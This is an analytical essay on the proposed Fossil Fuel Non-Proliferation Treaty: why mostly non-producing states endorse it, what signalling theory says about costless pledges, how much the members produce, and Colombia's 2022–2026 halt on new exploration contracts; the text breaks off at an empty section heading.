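# Pledges by non-producers and restraint by producers, in fossil fuels and in AI

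## What the fossil fuel treaty asks, and what makes a pledge costly

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement to stop the expansion of coal, oil and gas extraction and to wind down existing extraction. It has no text yet and binds no one. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative, a campaign launched in 2020, promotes the idea and brings together the governments that support it. Vanuatu and Tuvalu, two Pacific island states, were the first to support it, in 2022. By November 2026 the group had grown to thirty countries, according to Head Topics' *Thirty Nations Unite for Fossil Fuel Treaty at COP31*. Most of them extract little or no fossil fuel, so they are mainly asking other countries to stop.

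The Initiative still predicts, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that as more countries join the treaty, pressure will grow on large producers such as the United States, Norway and Saudi Arabia until they act. Artificial intelligence also raises the question of whether pledges by non-producers can influence producers. A few companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable models, and most of the governments that might call for restraint have no such company in their jurisdiction. In both fields, the weight of a pledge depends partly on what the government gives up by making it, and economists and political scientists have explained fairly precisely why.

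### What the treaty would require

The proposed treaty has three parts. Governments would allow no new coal mines or oil and gas fields. They would phase out existing production on a schedule that takes account of what each country can afford. They would also fund the transition, and the Initiative wants wealthy countries to provide public finance, debt relief and technology to poorer ones, some of which drill to service their debts. The treaty would fill a gap in existing agreements. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers emissions but does not mention coal, oil or gas. Nearly 200 countries agreed at the UN climate summit of 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels, but they set no binding timetable.

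How much the treaty would require of its members is undecided. Derler, van Asselt and colleagues set out the options, without recommending any, in *Treaty Options Papers*, a set of briefings that the Initiative commissioned. Negotiators could ban new mines and fields, require absolute cuts in production, or let each government set its own cuts. They could also add trade measures against countries that stay out. Responses to breaches could range from help and an action plan to suspension of a member's rights and trade sanctions. A producer with large undeveloped reserves would lose a great deal under a ban, but possibly nothing under a target it chose itself. Peter Newell of the University of Sussex, who helped to originate the proposal, said in remarks carried by Changemakr Asia that large producers might one day want to join. It will then be difficult, he said, to keep enough countries behind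 a strong version when the producers push for a weak one.

No government has a mandate to negotiate the treaty. The Initiative divides its plan into five phases: launching the campaign, building a bloc of supportive states, securing a formal negotiating mandate, negotiating, and monitoring the result. It places itself in the second phase. According to e-mc2.gr's *What could a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty look like?*, drafting had not begun in mid-2025, partly because the organisers wanted to avoid early arguments and pressure. Derler and van Asselt's team list four ways to start negotiations: through the UN General Assembly, under the UN climate convention, through the UN Environment Assembly, or in a separate process run by willing states.

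The supporters lean towards the last. Their ministers met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026, just before a larger conference there on moving away from fossil fuels. They asked that conference to recognise the need for a treaty, the Initiative reported in *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need...* (2026). Some of the states present hoped the process could start treaty talks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28–29 April 2026* (2026). But the organisers had designed the conference for open discussion, without pressure to reach binding agreements. The next conference is due in Tuvalu in July 2027.

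### Endorsing and participating

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative has changed how it describes government support. In 2023 it announced that states were "joining the call" for a treaty. In 2024 it announced that the Marshall Islands (in May) and Micronesia (in September) had endorsed the proposal. In June 2025 its headline described Saint Kitts and Nevis as the seventeenth state "participating in discussions". Since then it has mostly reserved "endorse" for cities, organisations and individuals.

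A government that endorses a fossil fuel treaty declares that one should exist. A government that participates sends officials to discuss one, which it could in principle do while doubting the result. "Participating", the later wording, therefore implies less about a government's aims and slightly more about its conduct. Attendance is a rough check on that conduct. Seventeen states belonged to the group when its officials met in Brasilia in October 2025, and nine of them were represented, according to the list in *Participating Nations working towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty meet for 4th Senior Officials Meeting* (2025).

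The change of wording makes no legal difference. At that meeting Gillian Cooper, the Initiative's political director, told the delegates that states were committing only to join the discussion, with "no legal or financial obligations" at this stage. "Endorsement" is still a convenient name for a government's public support under either wording, though it entails little. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Get Involved* suggests that national governments can also urge other countries to join, host meetings, and work on plans to phase out fossil fuels at home, but membership doesn't require any of these.

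Joining can still take political effort, because a government may have to argue for it in its own legislature. An official from Ghana said in Santa Marta that his country's entry would have to go through cabinet and then parliament. Seven months later, Ghana was among the newcomers. Also in Santa Marta, Imran Williams, Saint Lucia's director of finance, asked how anyone would track a phase-out. He warned that without tracking, some nations might commit to one with no evidence to support the commitment.

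### Cheap talk

Williams's worry is a standard problem in game theory. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Even a sincere statement is cheap talk if an insincere speaker could have made it just as easily.

Sometimes such talk carries no information. Suppose every government wants to pass for a climate leader, whatever it intends to do with its oil. Then every government says the same thing, and a sensible listener ignores them all. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes, and it is the only kind of equilibrium when the speaker wants the same response from the listener regardless of the truth.

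Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk is always worthless and the view that it generally leads to efficient outcomes. Its value depends on how far the interests of speaker and listener coincide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the classic demonstration in 1982, and their model can be applied here with an island government as the speaker and a larger, friendly state as the listener. The island knows how severe the damage from warming will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger state does not know, considers every value equally likely, and has to choose how fast to phase out its oil, also on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants the speed to match the severity. The island wants the speed to exceed the severity by 0.1, because it suffers more of the damage, but by no more than that, because it buys fuel too.

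The island cannot credibly report an exact figure for the severity. If the larger state believed exact figures, the island would add 0.1 to each of them, and the larger state would learn to discount them. The island can credibly give a vaguer report, saying "mild" when the severity is below 0.3 and "severe" when it is above. The larger state responds to each message by picking the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "severe". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the island's ideal speed is 0.4, midway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the messages. It does better with "mild" below 0.3 and with "severe" above, so it has reason to report the range truthfully. Finer reports become possible as the gap between the two governments' preferred speeds narrows, but once the gap reaches 0.25, the island cannot credibly convey any information about the severity.

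Talk can also help governments act together. Farrell studied firms that might enter a market with room for only one, where each wants to be the one that enters but all lose if several do. Announcements that cost nothing and bound no one improved the firms' coordination, but could not make it complete when their interests conflicted even slightly. States that want a treaty have a roughly similar problem, because they must agree on a forum, a host and the order in which they will act. Kevin Hope, an ambassador for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, complained in November 2026 that countries had no framework for deciding who must act first. Endorsements can help states that want to found a treaty find one another, even if everyone else ignores them.

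### Costly signals

When a speaker and a listener have different interests, the listener needs some reason to believe that a liar would have behaved differently. Michael Spence gave the standard account in a 1973 paper about education and hiring. In his example, employers cannot tell apart two kinds of worker, worth 1 and 2 to a firm. Schooling adds nothing to productivity, but each unit costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the more productive worker gets the schooling, because it costs him 0.75 and raises his wage by 1. The less productive worker does not, because the same raise would cost him 1.5. This confirms the employers' belief that workers with that much schooling are more productive. The signal works only because schooling costs the less productive worker more.

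James Fearon applied the idea to international politics in 1997 and distinguished two ways for a government to make its words costly. It can sink costs by spending money at the outset that it cannot recover, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though they then run a greater risk of an unwanted war.

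Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more. Installment costs fall due over time after the signal. Reducible costs come at the start, but a government that follows through recovers some of them because the early spending makes the later action cheaper. All four mechanisms apply fairly easily to oil. A government sinks costs when it buys back drilling licences and cancels them, and it ties its hands when it promises in a treaty to compensate its partners if it resumes drilling. A contract to pay oil workers' pensions for twenty years creates installment costs. Investment in an industry to replace oil is a reducible cost, since it pays off best if the country does give up oil.

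In Quek's experiments, each mechanism raised credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. Experienced politicians seem to interpret such signals largely in line with the theory. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's mechanisms affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged resolve. These studies concern conflict between states, so applying them to energy policy is an analogy, though a close one.

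A decision to award no new exploration contracts doesn't fit neatly into any of the four boxes. Production starts years after exploration, so most of the lost revenue would have come late, and the loss largely ends when a successor resumes the auctions. Such a decision costs more than a speech, but it costs less and is weaker evidence of commitment than its wording may suggest.

### One state in five

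A small calculation shows how much it matters what a state gives up by signing. Of 100 hypothetical oil-producing states, 20 are willing to stop drilling for new oil and 80 are not. An outside observer knows these proportions but cannot tell which states are willing, so before any state signs, the observer gives each one a 20% chance of being willing.

Suppose 20 of 100 states are willing to leave oil in the ground, and signing brings a state praise and goodwill worth $100 million. If signing costs nothing, all 100 states sign, and an observer who sees a signature still puts the chance that the state is willing at 20%. If every signatory must instead cancel its next round of drilling licences, an unwilling state would lose $300 million. A willing state would count its net loss as $50 million, because it places some value on leaving the oil in the ground. The benefit of signing exceeds the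 loss only for the 20 willing states, so only they sign, and a signature raises the observer's estimate to 100%.

Real conditions will often keep out some unwilling states but not all. If a share *q* of the unwilling states signs along with all the willing ones, an observer should put the probability that a signatory is willing at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*). If a quarter of the unwilling states sign, that probability is 50%.

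| Terms of signing | Who signs | Belief after a signature | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | All 100 | 20% | No state refuses |
| Moderately costly | 20 willing, 20 unwilling | 50% | 0% |
| Costly enough to deter every unwilling state | 20 willing | 100% | 0% |

A producer state may be willing to sign because it cares about the climate or because its fields are nearly empty. Both kinds of state sign under the strict condition, so we can't tell from a signature which reason applies. A signature shows that the state found the loss acceptable, perhaps only because the loss was small.

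A country with no oil has no licensing round to cancel, so it gives up nothing by signing the strict version, whose condition kept 80 producers away. A non-producer that would drill if it found oil signs as readily as one that would not. Its signature should therefore not change an observer's estimate of its willingness to forgo revenue, whether that estimate was 20% or any other figure. Tuvalu might well leave a giant oilfield untouched, but it has never had one, so nobody knows.

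The same signature can be good evidence of what the country wants others to do. Limits on supply tend to raise fuel prices, and most non-producers import their fuel. Suppose that six of ten such countries fear warming more than expensive fuel, and the other four fear expensive fuel more. If all ten think the treaty might work, the four have a reason not to sign. If none of the four signs, a signature raises an observer's estimate that a country really wants producers to stop from 60% to 100%. If all ten expect the treaty to fail, the four may sign to win praise, and the estimate then stays at 60%. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative makes a fairly modest claim, that participating countries are showing support for an international agreement and a willingness to cooperate in reaching it.

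Alex Rafalowicz, the Initiative's director, argues in the International Bar Association's *Climate's coalition of the willing* that a new agreement affects countries outside it by putting pressure on them to comply with what other states are doing and by shifting markets. The pressure can in principle work without any sacrifice by the signatories, if producers care what the signatories want. Markets will shift only if the signatories buy, sell or finance enough fuel to move them.

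### Do treaties screen their members or constrain them?

Members usually keep their treaty promises, but this does not show that the treaty changed what they did. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. They argued that many agreements show high compliance because they are shallow, with governments promising little beyond what they already meant to do. Deeper agreements, they argued, give members more reason to cheat and so need stronger enforcement.

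Of the 100 oil states, the 20 that sign under the strict condition all stop drilling, and the other 80 all drill. Compliance among members is perfect, but the 20 would have been willing to stop without the treaty. This is an example of the selection effect, the tendency of states to join agreements that require only what they would do anyway. A treaty that better separates the willing from the unwilling is a better signal, but its members' compliance is weaker evidence of whether the treaty changed anything.

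In 2005, political scientists disagreed over whether treaties constrain the governments that sign them or only screen for those that would comply anyway. They studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which commits governments that accept it not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it were markedly less likely to impose restrictions, and took this as evidence that the legal commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied that the countries that signed differed from the rest in ways that researchers cannot observe directly, such as political will. When she adjusted for this with a statistical model of the decision to sign, little constraining effect remained. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins accepted that selection was a serious problem but rejected her conclusion. They argued that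 a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the unobserved factors. They instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect.

Neither method settles the question. Matching corrects only for differences that researchers have measured, and von Stein's correction for unmeasured differences is only as reliable as its assumptions. Simmons and Hopkins seem right that screening and constraint are compatible, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

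So far, the fossil fuel treaty seems to select countries that were already willing rather than constrain those that join. An endorsement creates no obligation, so there is no legal constraint to detect, and the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative (2025) calls its model a "coalition of the willing", so the selection is deliberate. The best evidence of constraint would come from a government that inherits a commitment it dislikes and keeps it, because something other than its own preference must then be keeping it in. Colombia, the largest producer in the group, elected a government that disliked the commitment in 2026. Grattan reported in *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* that within months the country had left the Santa Marta coalition it helped to found.

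### Four questions for each case

Any pledge of restraint, over oil, weapons or AI, can face the same four questions.

1. **What did anyone give up?** The measure is the gap between what the state or company did and what it would have done without the pledge. A ban on drilling where there is no oil scores zero, and a ban over depleted fields scores little more.
2. **Who gave it up?** A loss borne by a large producer tells other producers something that a small state's signature cannot. It also matters whether the government that made the pledge bore the loss itself or left it to a successor, a region or a company.
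3. **How hard was the step to reverse?** A minister can drop a policy in an afternoon. Repealing a statute takes a parliamentary majority, and cancelled licences may take years to replace.
4. **Who changed course because of it?** This is the hardest to answer, since it requires some idea of what the others would have done anyway. It is also the only one of the four on which a pledge that cost nothing could still score well.

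## Who has endorsed the treaty and how much they produce

Judging what the endorsers give up requires a full list of them and their production figures. The list is harder to complete than one would expect of a public campaign, because press reports named only the latest to join. All thirty are in the Global South, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*.

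### From eighteen members to thirty

The group grew slowly at first, from 12 members at the end of 2023 to 14 in November 2024, when the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative published *Growing bloc of countries seeking to negotiate a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (2024). Cambodia became the eighteenth at the UN climate summit in Belém in November 2025, according to Down To Earth's *COP30* (2025). The International Bar Association still counted 18 in August 2026, as did the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative on its home page in early September. Twelve more appeared within about ten weeks.

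| When they joined | Countries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tuvalu, Vanuatu | 2 |
| 2023 | Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Fiji, Nauru, Niue, Palau, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste, Tonga | 12 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | The Bahamas, Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 17 |
| November 2025 | Cambodia | 18 |
| By November 2026 | Ghana, Guatemala, Kenya, Nepal, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and at least six others | 30 |

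The names of the six identified newcomers come from a Turkish news article, *Antalya'daki COP31'de Fosil Yakıt Anlaşması'na imza atan ülke sayısı 30'a yükseldi*. According to its headline, all thirty countries have signed the treaty, but there is no treaty to sign yet.

Some of the other newcomers were probably observers before. In April 2026 ten non-member states observed the group's ministerial meeting, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026). Four of them (Ghana, Kenya, Nepal and Panama) have since joined. The other six are the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Malawi, the Maldives, Saint Lucia and Spain. Adding all six would bring the total to exactly thirty, but Spain is not in the Global South. Malawi is a plausible newcomer because its deputy minister of natural resources said after the Santa Marta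 conference that the transition needed a treaty, in remarks published by the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative.

It is also possible that the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative now counts more loosely. Just before the November summit, its *COP31* referred to a bloc of "25+ nations", and April's 18 members and 10 observers already totaled 28.

It is unclear whether Colombia is still one of the thirty. It has left the Santa Marta coalition, but that is a separate group that grew out of a conference of 57 countries, most of which never endorsed the treaty. Colombia's environment ministry and presidency did not answer questions about the withdrawal, according to Business Standard's *Fossil fuel transition coalition presses ahead after Colombia's exit* (2026). Neither the Initiative nor the Colombian government seems to have announced a departure from the treaty group. Joining created no legal obligation,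 so Colombia could stop attending without renouncing anything. Its new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office promising to revive exploration, so he is unlikely to support a ban on new fields even if Colombia is still listed.

### What the members extract

Few of the members extract much coal, oil or gas. The country figures below are rounded estimates for 2024, and the world totals are based on the Energy Institute's standard annual review of energy statistics. Estimates of Colombia's gas and Pakistan's coal differ by a tenth or more, but this hardly affects the shares of the world totals.

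| | Oil (thousand barrels a day) | Gas (billion cubic metres a year) | Coal (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 775 | 10 | 60 |
| Pakistan | 70 | 30 | 17 |
| Ghana | 130 | 3 | 0 |
| Guatemala and Timor-Leste | 10 | under 1 | 0 |
| **Group total** | **985** | **43** | **77** |
| World | 97,000 | 4,120 | 9,200 |
| Share with Colombia | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Share without Colombia | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

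The endorsers' share of oil production is 985 / 97,000, or about 1.0%, with Colombia and (985 − 775) / 97,000, or about 0.2%, without it. Cambodia and Nepal mine too little coal to matter here. A large producer among the unnamed newcomers would change the totals, but the Initiative would surely have publicized its endorsement.

The group extracts 5.0 exajoules of fossil fuels a year (2.0 of oil, 1.5 of gas and 1.5 of coal), or roughly 1% of the world total of about 526. Without Colombia, it extracts about 1.9 exajoules, or 0.4%. These figures are based on about 2 exajoules a year for each million barrels of oil a day, about 0.036 for each billion cubic metres of gas, and about 0.02 for each million tonnes of average coal.

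Norway, one of the producers the Initiative hopes to influence, pumps about 2 million barrels of oil a day, twice as much as the whole group. If Colombia has in fact left, the group grew from eighteen members in late 2025 to thirty in late 2026, but its output fell by three quarters, from about 850,000 barrels a day to about 210,000.

Pakistan would then be the largest producer left, and it already extracts about three times as much gas as Colombia. It joined to "embrace a renewable energy future", according to a December 2024 headline collected in the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Newsroom*. In October 2025 it accepted bids for 23 offshore exploration blocks in its first offshore round for nearly two decades. Ghana and Timor-Leste also remain interested in drilling. Only Colombia has both endorsed the treaty and deliberately limited its own future output on a large scale.

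### Why low producers sign

Ministers most often cite climate damage as their reason for supporting the treaty. Guatemala's environment minister, Edwin Castellanos, said at COP31 that his country emits about 0.13% of the world's greenhouse gases. Head Topics reported that drought had cut Guatemala's river flows by 30 to 35% in 2026. Panama's climate envoy, Juan Carlos Monterrey, told the April meeting that droughts, floods and similar hazards could cost his country from about 1% to over 2% of GDP a year.

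Damage on that scale is a good reason to want a treaty, but a weaker reason to join the campaign for one. Guatemala would benefit from a treaty that slowed warming even if it hadn't supported it, and one more small supporter barely changes the chance of getting it, so Guatemala needs some other reason to join.

Fuel bills are part of why importers endorse the treaty. Pakistan spends roughly $16 billion a year on imported petroleum products, crude oil and gas. Down To Earth's *19 governments call for fossil fuel phase-out roadmap* (2026) reports that governments consulted before the Santa Marta conference listed import dependence and fuel price shocks among their vulnerabilities. But a ban on new fields would tend to raise the price of the fuel importers still had to buy, so they gain from the treaty mainly if it helps them stop buying. Guatemala has made some progress towards that, with 66%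 of its electricity from renewable sources and a target of 80% by 2035. Kenya has a clean grid but still runs its transport on oil.

The promise of finance is therefore important. When Cambodia joined, its representative said that developing countries could not make the transition alone and needed climate finance and technology. Castellanos asked for debt relief, and Malawi's delegate in Santa Marta asked for "fiscal space". Members have discussed a Global Just Transition Fund, a Debt Resolution Facility and a club of fuel importers and exporters, but none of these has any money yet. At COP31 the EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, said that any conversation about "new fresh money is dead in the water". The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative quoted his remark with some bitterness.

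The treaty's membership is fairly good evidence that finance affects who endorses it. If producing no fossil fuels were enough to make a country join, rich non-producers would join too. Luxembourg and Finland extract no coal, oil or gas, and both backed a softer declaration on the transition in Belém, but neither has endorsed the treaty. Both would be asked to pay into the fund, whereas Malawi or Nepal would expect to draw on it. Other explanations are possible, such as the EU's habit of negotiating as a bloc, so the comparison is only suggestive.

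Small states also gain standing through roles that require no oil revenue. Tuvalu, which has around ten thousand inhabitants, will join Ireland in hosting the next conference on leaving fossil fuels. An official from Ghana said in April that his country hoped to become a major mobiliser for the treaty in Africa, starting with its western neighbours.

Standing can become bargaining power where decisions need consensus. Panama's environment minister, Juan Carlos Navarro, announced that his country would formally object to any COP31 agreement that did not mention fossil fuels, allAfrica's *COP31* reported. Governments failed to adopt the summit's main decision, whose final text left out fossil fuels. But Panama could have made the same threat without endorsing the treaty, and France, which has not endorsed it, led the protest alongside Panama. And while a veto can block a text, it cannot make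 Saudi Arabia accept one.

Having no fossil fuel revenue makes it easy for countries to endorse the treaty but does not explain why they want to, since dozens of other countries that produce almost nothing have not endorsed it. Low output seems close to a precondition for endorsing, with Colombia as the main exception. Need and ambition help to explain which low producers endorse.

### How far endorsement is really costless

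Supporters can fairly object to the word "costless". A small state that criticises oil producers may lose aid, deter investors, or commit itself to giving up oil it has not yet found. The evidence for these risks differs.

In October 2025 the United States threatened visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against countries that supported a carbon price on international shipping. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. A Pacific island country considering the fossil fuel treaty could reasonably fear retaliation too. But the shipping measure was a finished text that would have charged ships money, whereas endorsing the treaty imposes no charge on anyone. In March 2024 Congress approved about $7.1 billion over twenty years for the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia, which both depend heavily on American aid, endorsed the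 treaty later that year, and neither seems to have lost any of the money over it.

The endorsements have so far given investors little to object to. Seven months after Pakistan joined, President Trump announced a deal to help it develop its oil reserves. Monterrey complained in April that lawsuits by investors were preventing Panama from stopping new fossil fuel projects. Those lawsuits make restraint expensive for a small treasury, but they result from blocking a project, which endorsing the treaty does not do.

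Future discoveries are the most serious of the three. Guyana produced no oil until the end of 2019, but by 2024 it was pumping more than 600,000 barrels a day, nearly as much as Colombia. A non-producer can therefore have a lot to lose. Kenya found oil in Turkana in 2012 but had not begun commercial production by 2025. In the Bahamas, a company drilled an offshore well in the winter of 2020–21 and found no commercial quantity of oil. Opposing drilling became easier after that.

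Suppose a small state has a 2% chance of one day finding oil worth $10 billion to its treasury. Ignoring the delay, that chance is worth $200 million. A binding ban on exploration would cost the state all of that. An endorsement isn't binding, but it might slightly embarrass a later government that wanted to drill. If it raised the chance of the state leaving the oil in the ground by 5 percentage points, the endorsement's expected cost would be $10 million.

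So "nearly costless" is the fairer description for most members. The drawbacks are real but small, and for some governments the praise and the hope of finance will outweigh them. They also seem too small to deter a state that intends to keep drilling, judging by Pakistan's offshore bidding round.

### The Powering Past Coal Alliance

Researchers have not yet tested statistically why states support the fossil fuel treaty, but they have tested why states join a similar initiative, the Powering Past Coal Alliance. Britain and Canada launched the alliance in 2017 for governments willing to close their coal power stations and build no more, apart from plants that capture their carbon. The pledge is voluntary, but it covers a member's own power stations, so joining is a bigger commitment than endorsing the treaty.

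In *Prospects for powering past coal*, Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues (2019) examined how much the pledges would achieve and whether the big coal users were likely to follow. They estimated that members would avoid emitting 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by closing plants before the end of their expected lives. That is about 0.7% of the roughly 240 billion tonnes that the world's existing coal plants would emit over their lifetimes.

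Jewell's team then compared members with non-members. Members mined and burned less coal and had older power stations, roughly as expected from the selection effect, since closing a plant that is about to retire costs little. Members were also richer and had more transparent and independent governments, so low cost did not fully explain who joined. The team concluded that phasing out coal would cost members less than it would cost China and India, and that members were better able to bear the cost.

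The treaty group's members resemble those of the early alliance only in having little to give up. Most of them are poor. If the same pattern holds for oil and gas, a producer will be more likely to accept limits when it is rich and well governed or when someone else pays. Colombia was an exception because it accepted limits despite the cost, and its policy lasted one presidential term.

Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023), in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, tested whether the alliance could grow by its own momentum. They used REMIND, a computer model of the world's economy and energy system, and added the observed links between a country's energy economy and its decision to join. The model projects each country's coal use, estimates its probability of joining, applies the phase-out to the countries that join, and repeats the process with the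 new prices and energy mix. They estimated a less than 5% chance that the whole world would join under current policies.

They also found that emissions can leak within the alliance. When members stop burning coal for electricity, coal becomes cheaper, and other industries in the same countries can burn more of it. A pledge that covers only power stations may therefore cut emissions by less than its members expect. The fossil fuel treaty would avoid this problem because it would limit extraction, which would make fuel more expensive. It would have a different leak, since producers outside the treaty would gain from the higher price.

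Both studies are based on countries' behavior up to the time of writing, and the alliance has since attracted some heavier coal users than its early record might suggest. Germany joined in 2019, the United States in 2023 and South Korea, which has one of the world's largest coal fleets, in November 2025. Their joining is the best argument against dismissing small coalitions. But it is unclear whether the alliance changed what these countries did. Germany's coal commission had proposed an exit date months before Germany joined, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, had campaigned on closing coal plants by 2040. In the United States, the next administration ordered old coal plants to stay open. China and India, which burn about 70% of the world's coal, had not joined by the end of 2025.

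In some of the harder cases, money seems to have mattered more than the example set by others. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out but expensive if extended to major emitters*, found that more than half of the countries with phase-out pledges planned to compensate those who would lose from it. The planned compensation came to over $200 billion worldwide, about half of it from international schemes. Extending similar terms to China and India could require more than all current international climate finance. The treaty group's plans include nothing close to that sum.

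### A broad bloc or a strong text

The treaty's promoters want a large membership and a ban on new fields, but past texts on the subject suggest that it is hard to have both.

| Text | Governments in support | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of the 2023 UN climate summit | Nearly 200 | A transition away from fossil fuels, with no binding timetable |
| Call for a roadmap, November 2025 | 82 | A voluntary plan on terms that each government sets |
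| Belém Declaration, November 2025 | 24 | A minimum standard of ambition for transition plans |
| Fossil fuel treaty, November 2025 | 18 | A binding agreement to end expansion and wind down production |

Dialogue Earth's *COP30* gives the count for the roadmap, and the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative gives the count for the declaration. More demanding proposals drew fewer endorsements. This is only rough evidence, since the campaigns had different sponsors and different amounts of time, and even the eighteen had made no binding commitments.

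Large producers do join efforts to move away from fossil fuels when they can choose their own pace. Australia and Mexico backed the Belém Declaration but not the treaty. Australia mines about 5% of the world's coal, around six times as much as the whole treaty group, including Colombia. Nearly half of the 59 nations at the Santa Marta conference were fossil fuel producers, according to Common Dreams' *'Only the Beginning'*, and the conference produced no binding agreement.

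If the treaty group, with Colombia, ended all its extraction tomorrow, it would remove about 1% of world supply before other producers responded. Producers of half the world's supply would remove 1.5% if each cut output by only 3%, so an agreement among them can be worth having even on weak terms. But governments may offer a 3% cut that they already expected, which would remove nothing extra. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative makes this complaint about the transition plans that European governments took to COP31, in which it found almost no new policies. The Initiative has an interest in finding these plans weak because its treaty competes with voluntary plans, but they do lack binding obligations.

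Some analysts prefer to start without reluctant countries. Forner, Grant and Hare (2026), in *Santa Marta opens a new front for fossil fuel phase out*, called the absence of some major producers from the conference "a feature, not a bug", because some countries use the UN talks to block progress. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a theoretical case for this approach in 1998. They argued that a group that starts with its keenest members and gradually admits others tends to reach a deeper agreement than one that includes everybody from the start, because the founders settle the rules while they still agree and each newcomer must accept them.

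The argument assumes that latecomers eventually want to join. Members of a trade bloc can offer access to their markets, and the European Union has used that offer to get large changes from applicants. The fossil fuel treaty's members have little to offer Saudi Arabia or Norway, so the treaty's rules may stay strict because no large producer ever asks to join.

*Pathways to an International Agreement to Leave Fossil Fuels in the Ground* (2022), by Peter Newell and Harro van Asselt, compares two routes: a club of willing countries and a conventional environmental treaty open to all. Newell and van Asselt thought clubs would most likely form first, around particular fuels and groups of countries, and create demand for a wider agreement. Newell has more recently warned that producers who join will press for a weak version, a problem that would arise once the club opened to more countries. A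 founding group of states with nothing to lose could hold out for a strong text, but it would also have the least to offer in exchange.

The choice between many members and strong commitments may be less stark than this suggests. Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that the conflict between the two arises largely because theorists assume that every member must accept the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join on easier terms without weakening what the others have promised. The treaty's principle that phase-out dates should depend on what each country can afford already partly reflects this idea. Ghana could have longer than Norway, and a fund could pay for part of the difference. But the easier terms would have to go to poor countries, and the producers with the most to lose include some of the world's richest states.

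## Colombia's halt on new exploration contracts, 2022 to 2026

Colombia began restraining its oil and gas industry before it endorsed the treaty, without waiting for richer countries to pay. Gustavo Petro, then a left-wing senator, promised in his 2022 presidential campaign to grant no new licences for oil and gas exploration and to drop two pilot projects for fracking, which extracts oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure liquid. This was a bold platform in a country that depends partly on fuel exports. Edwards (2025), in *The Petro government’s big gamble on ending fossil fuel licensing*, puts the energy and mining sector's share of exports at 56%.

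### From campaign promise to policy

Petro took office in August 2022, but his ministers disagreed publicly for the next five months about whether the promise was government policy. In early October Belizza Ruiz, the deputy minister for energy, said there would be no new exploration contracts, though existing ones would continue. The finance minister, José Antonio Ocampo, replied, "that decision, forgive me for telling the vice minister, has not been made". Within days Irene Vélez, the minister of mines and energy, sided with her deputy. In November Ocampo told the Financial Times that the government would study the existing contracts before deciding.

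Ocampo's side of the cabinet worried about losing oil exports, which help keep the economy stable. Vélez argued that the government should not sign new contracts until it knew what the old ones could yield. Her ministry tried to settle the matter in December 2022 with a review of the existing contracts, which concluded that Colombia had enough gas until 2037 and possibly until 2042.

Colombia's proven gas reserves, which companies are reasonably certain they can extract at a profit, would have lasted about eight years. The ministry reached its dates of 2037 and beyond by also counting gas that companies had found but did not yet plan to produce, and gas they only hoped to find. Its case for signing no new exploration contracts therefore depended on companies finding more gas under existing contracts. Ruiz, whose name was on the review, said she had not approved it, and left the government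 early in 2023.

Vélez announced the halt anyway in January 2023, telling the World Economic Forum in Davos that Colombia had "decided not to award new oil and gas exploration contracts". She argued that the hydrocarbon economy would lose value as other countries decarbonised. Petro told journalists that tourism and clean energy could fill the gap in the short term, which Edwards considers too optimistic. Iván Duque, Petro's predecessor, called the decision "economic and social suicide".

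Ocampo left the cabinet that April, and the open disagreement faded. Quintero Díaz (2023) observed in *Colombia se suma al tratado para dejar atrás la extracción* that Petro's ministers of mines, finance and the environment sat together in the front row when he endorsed the treaty in December.

### How a government stops awarding contracts

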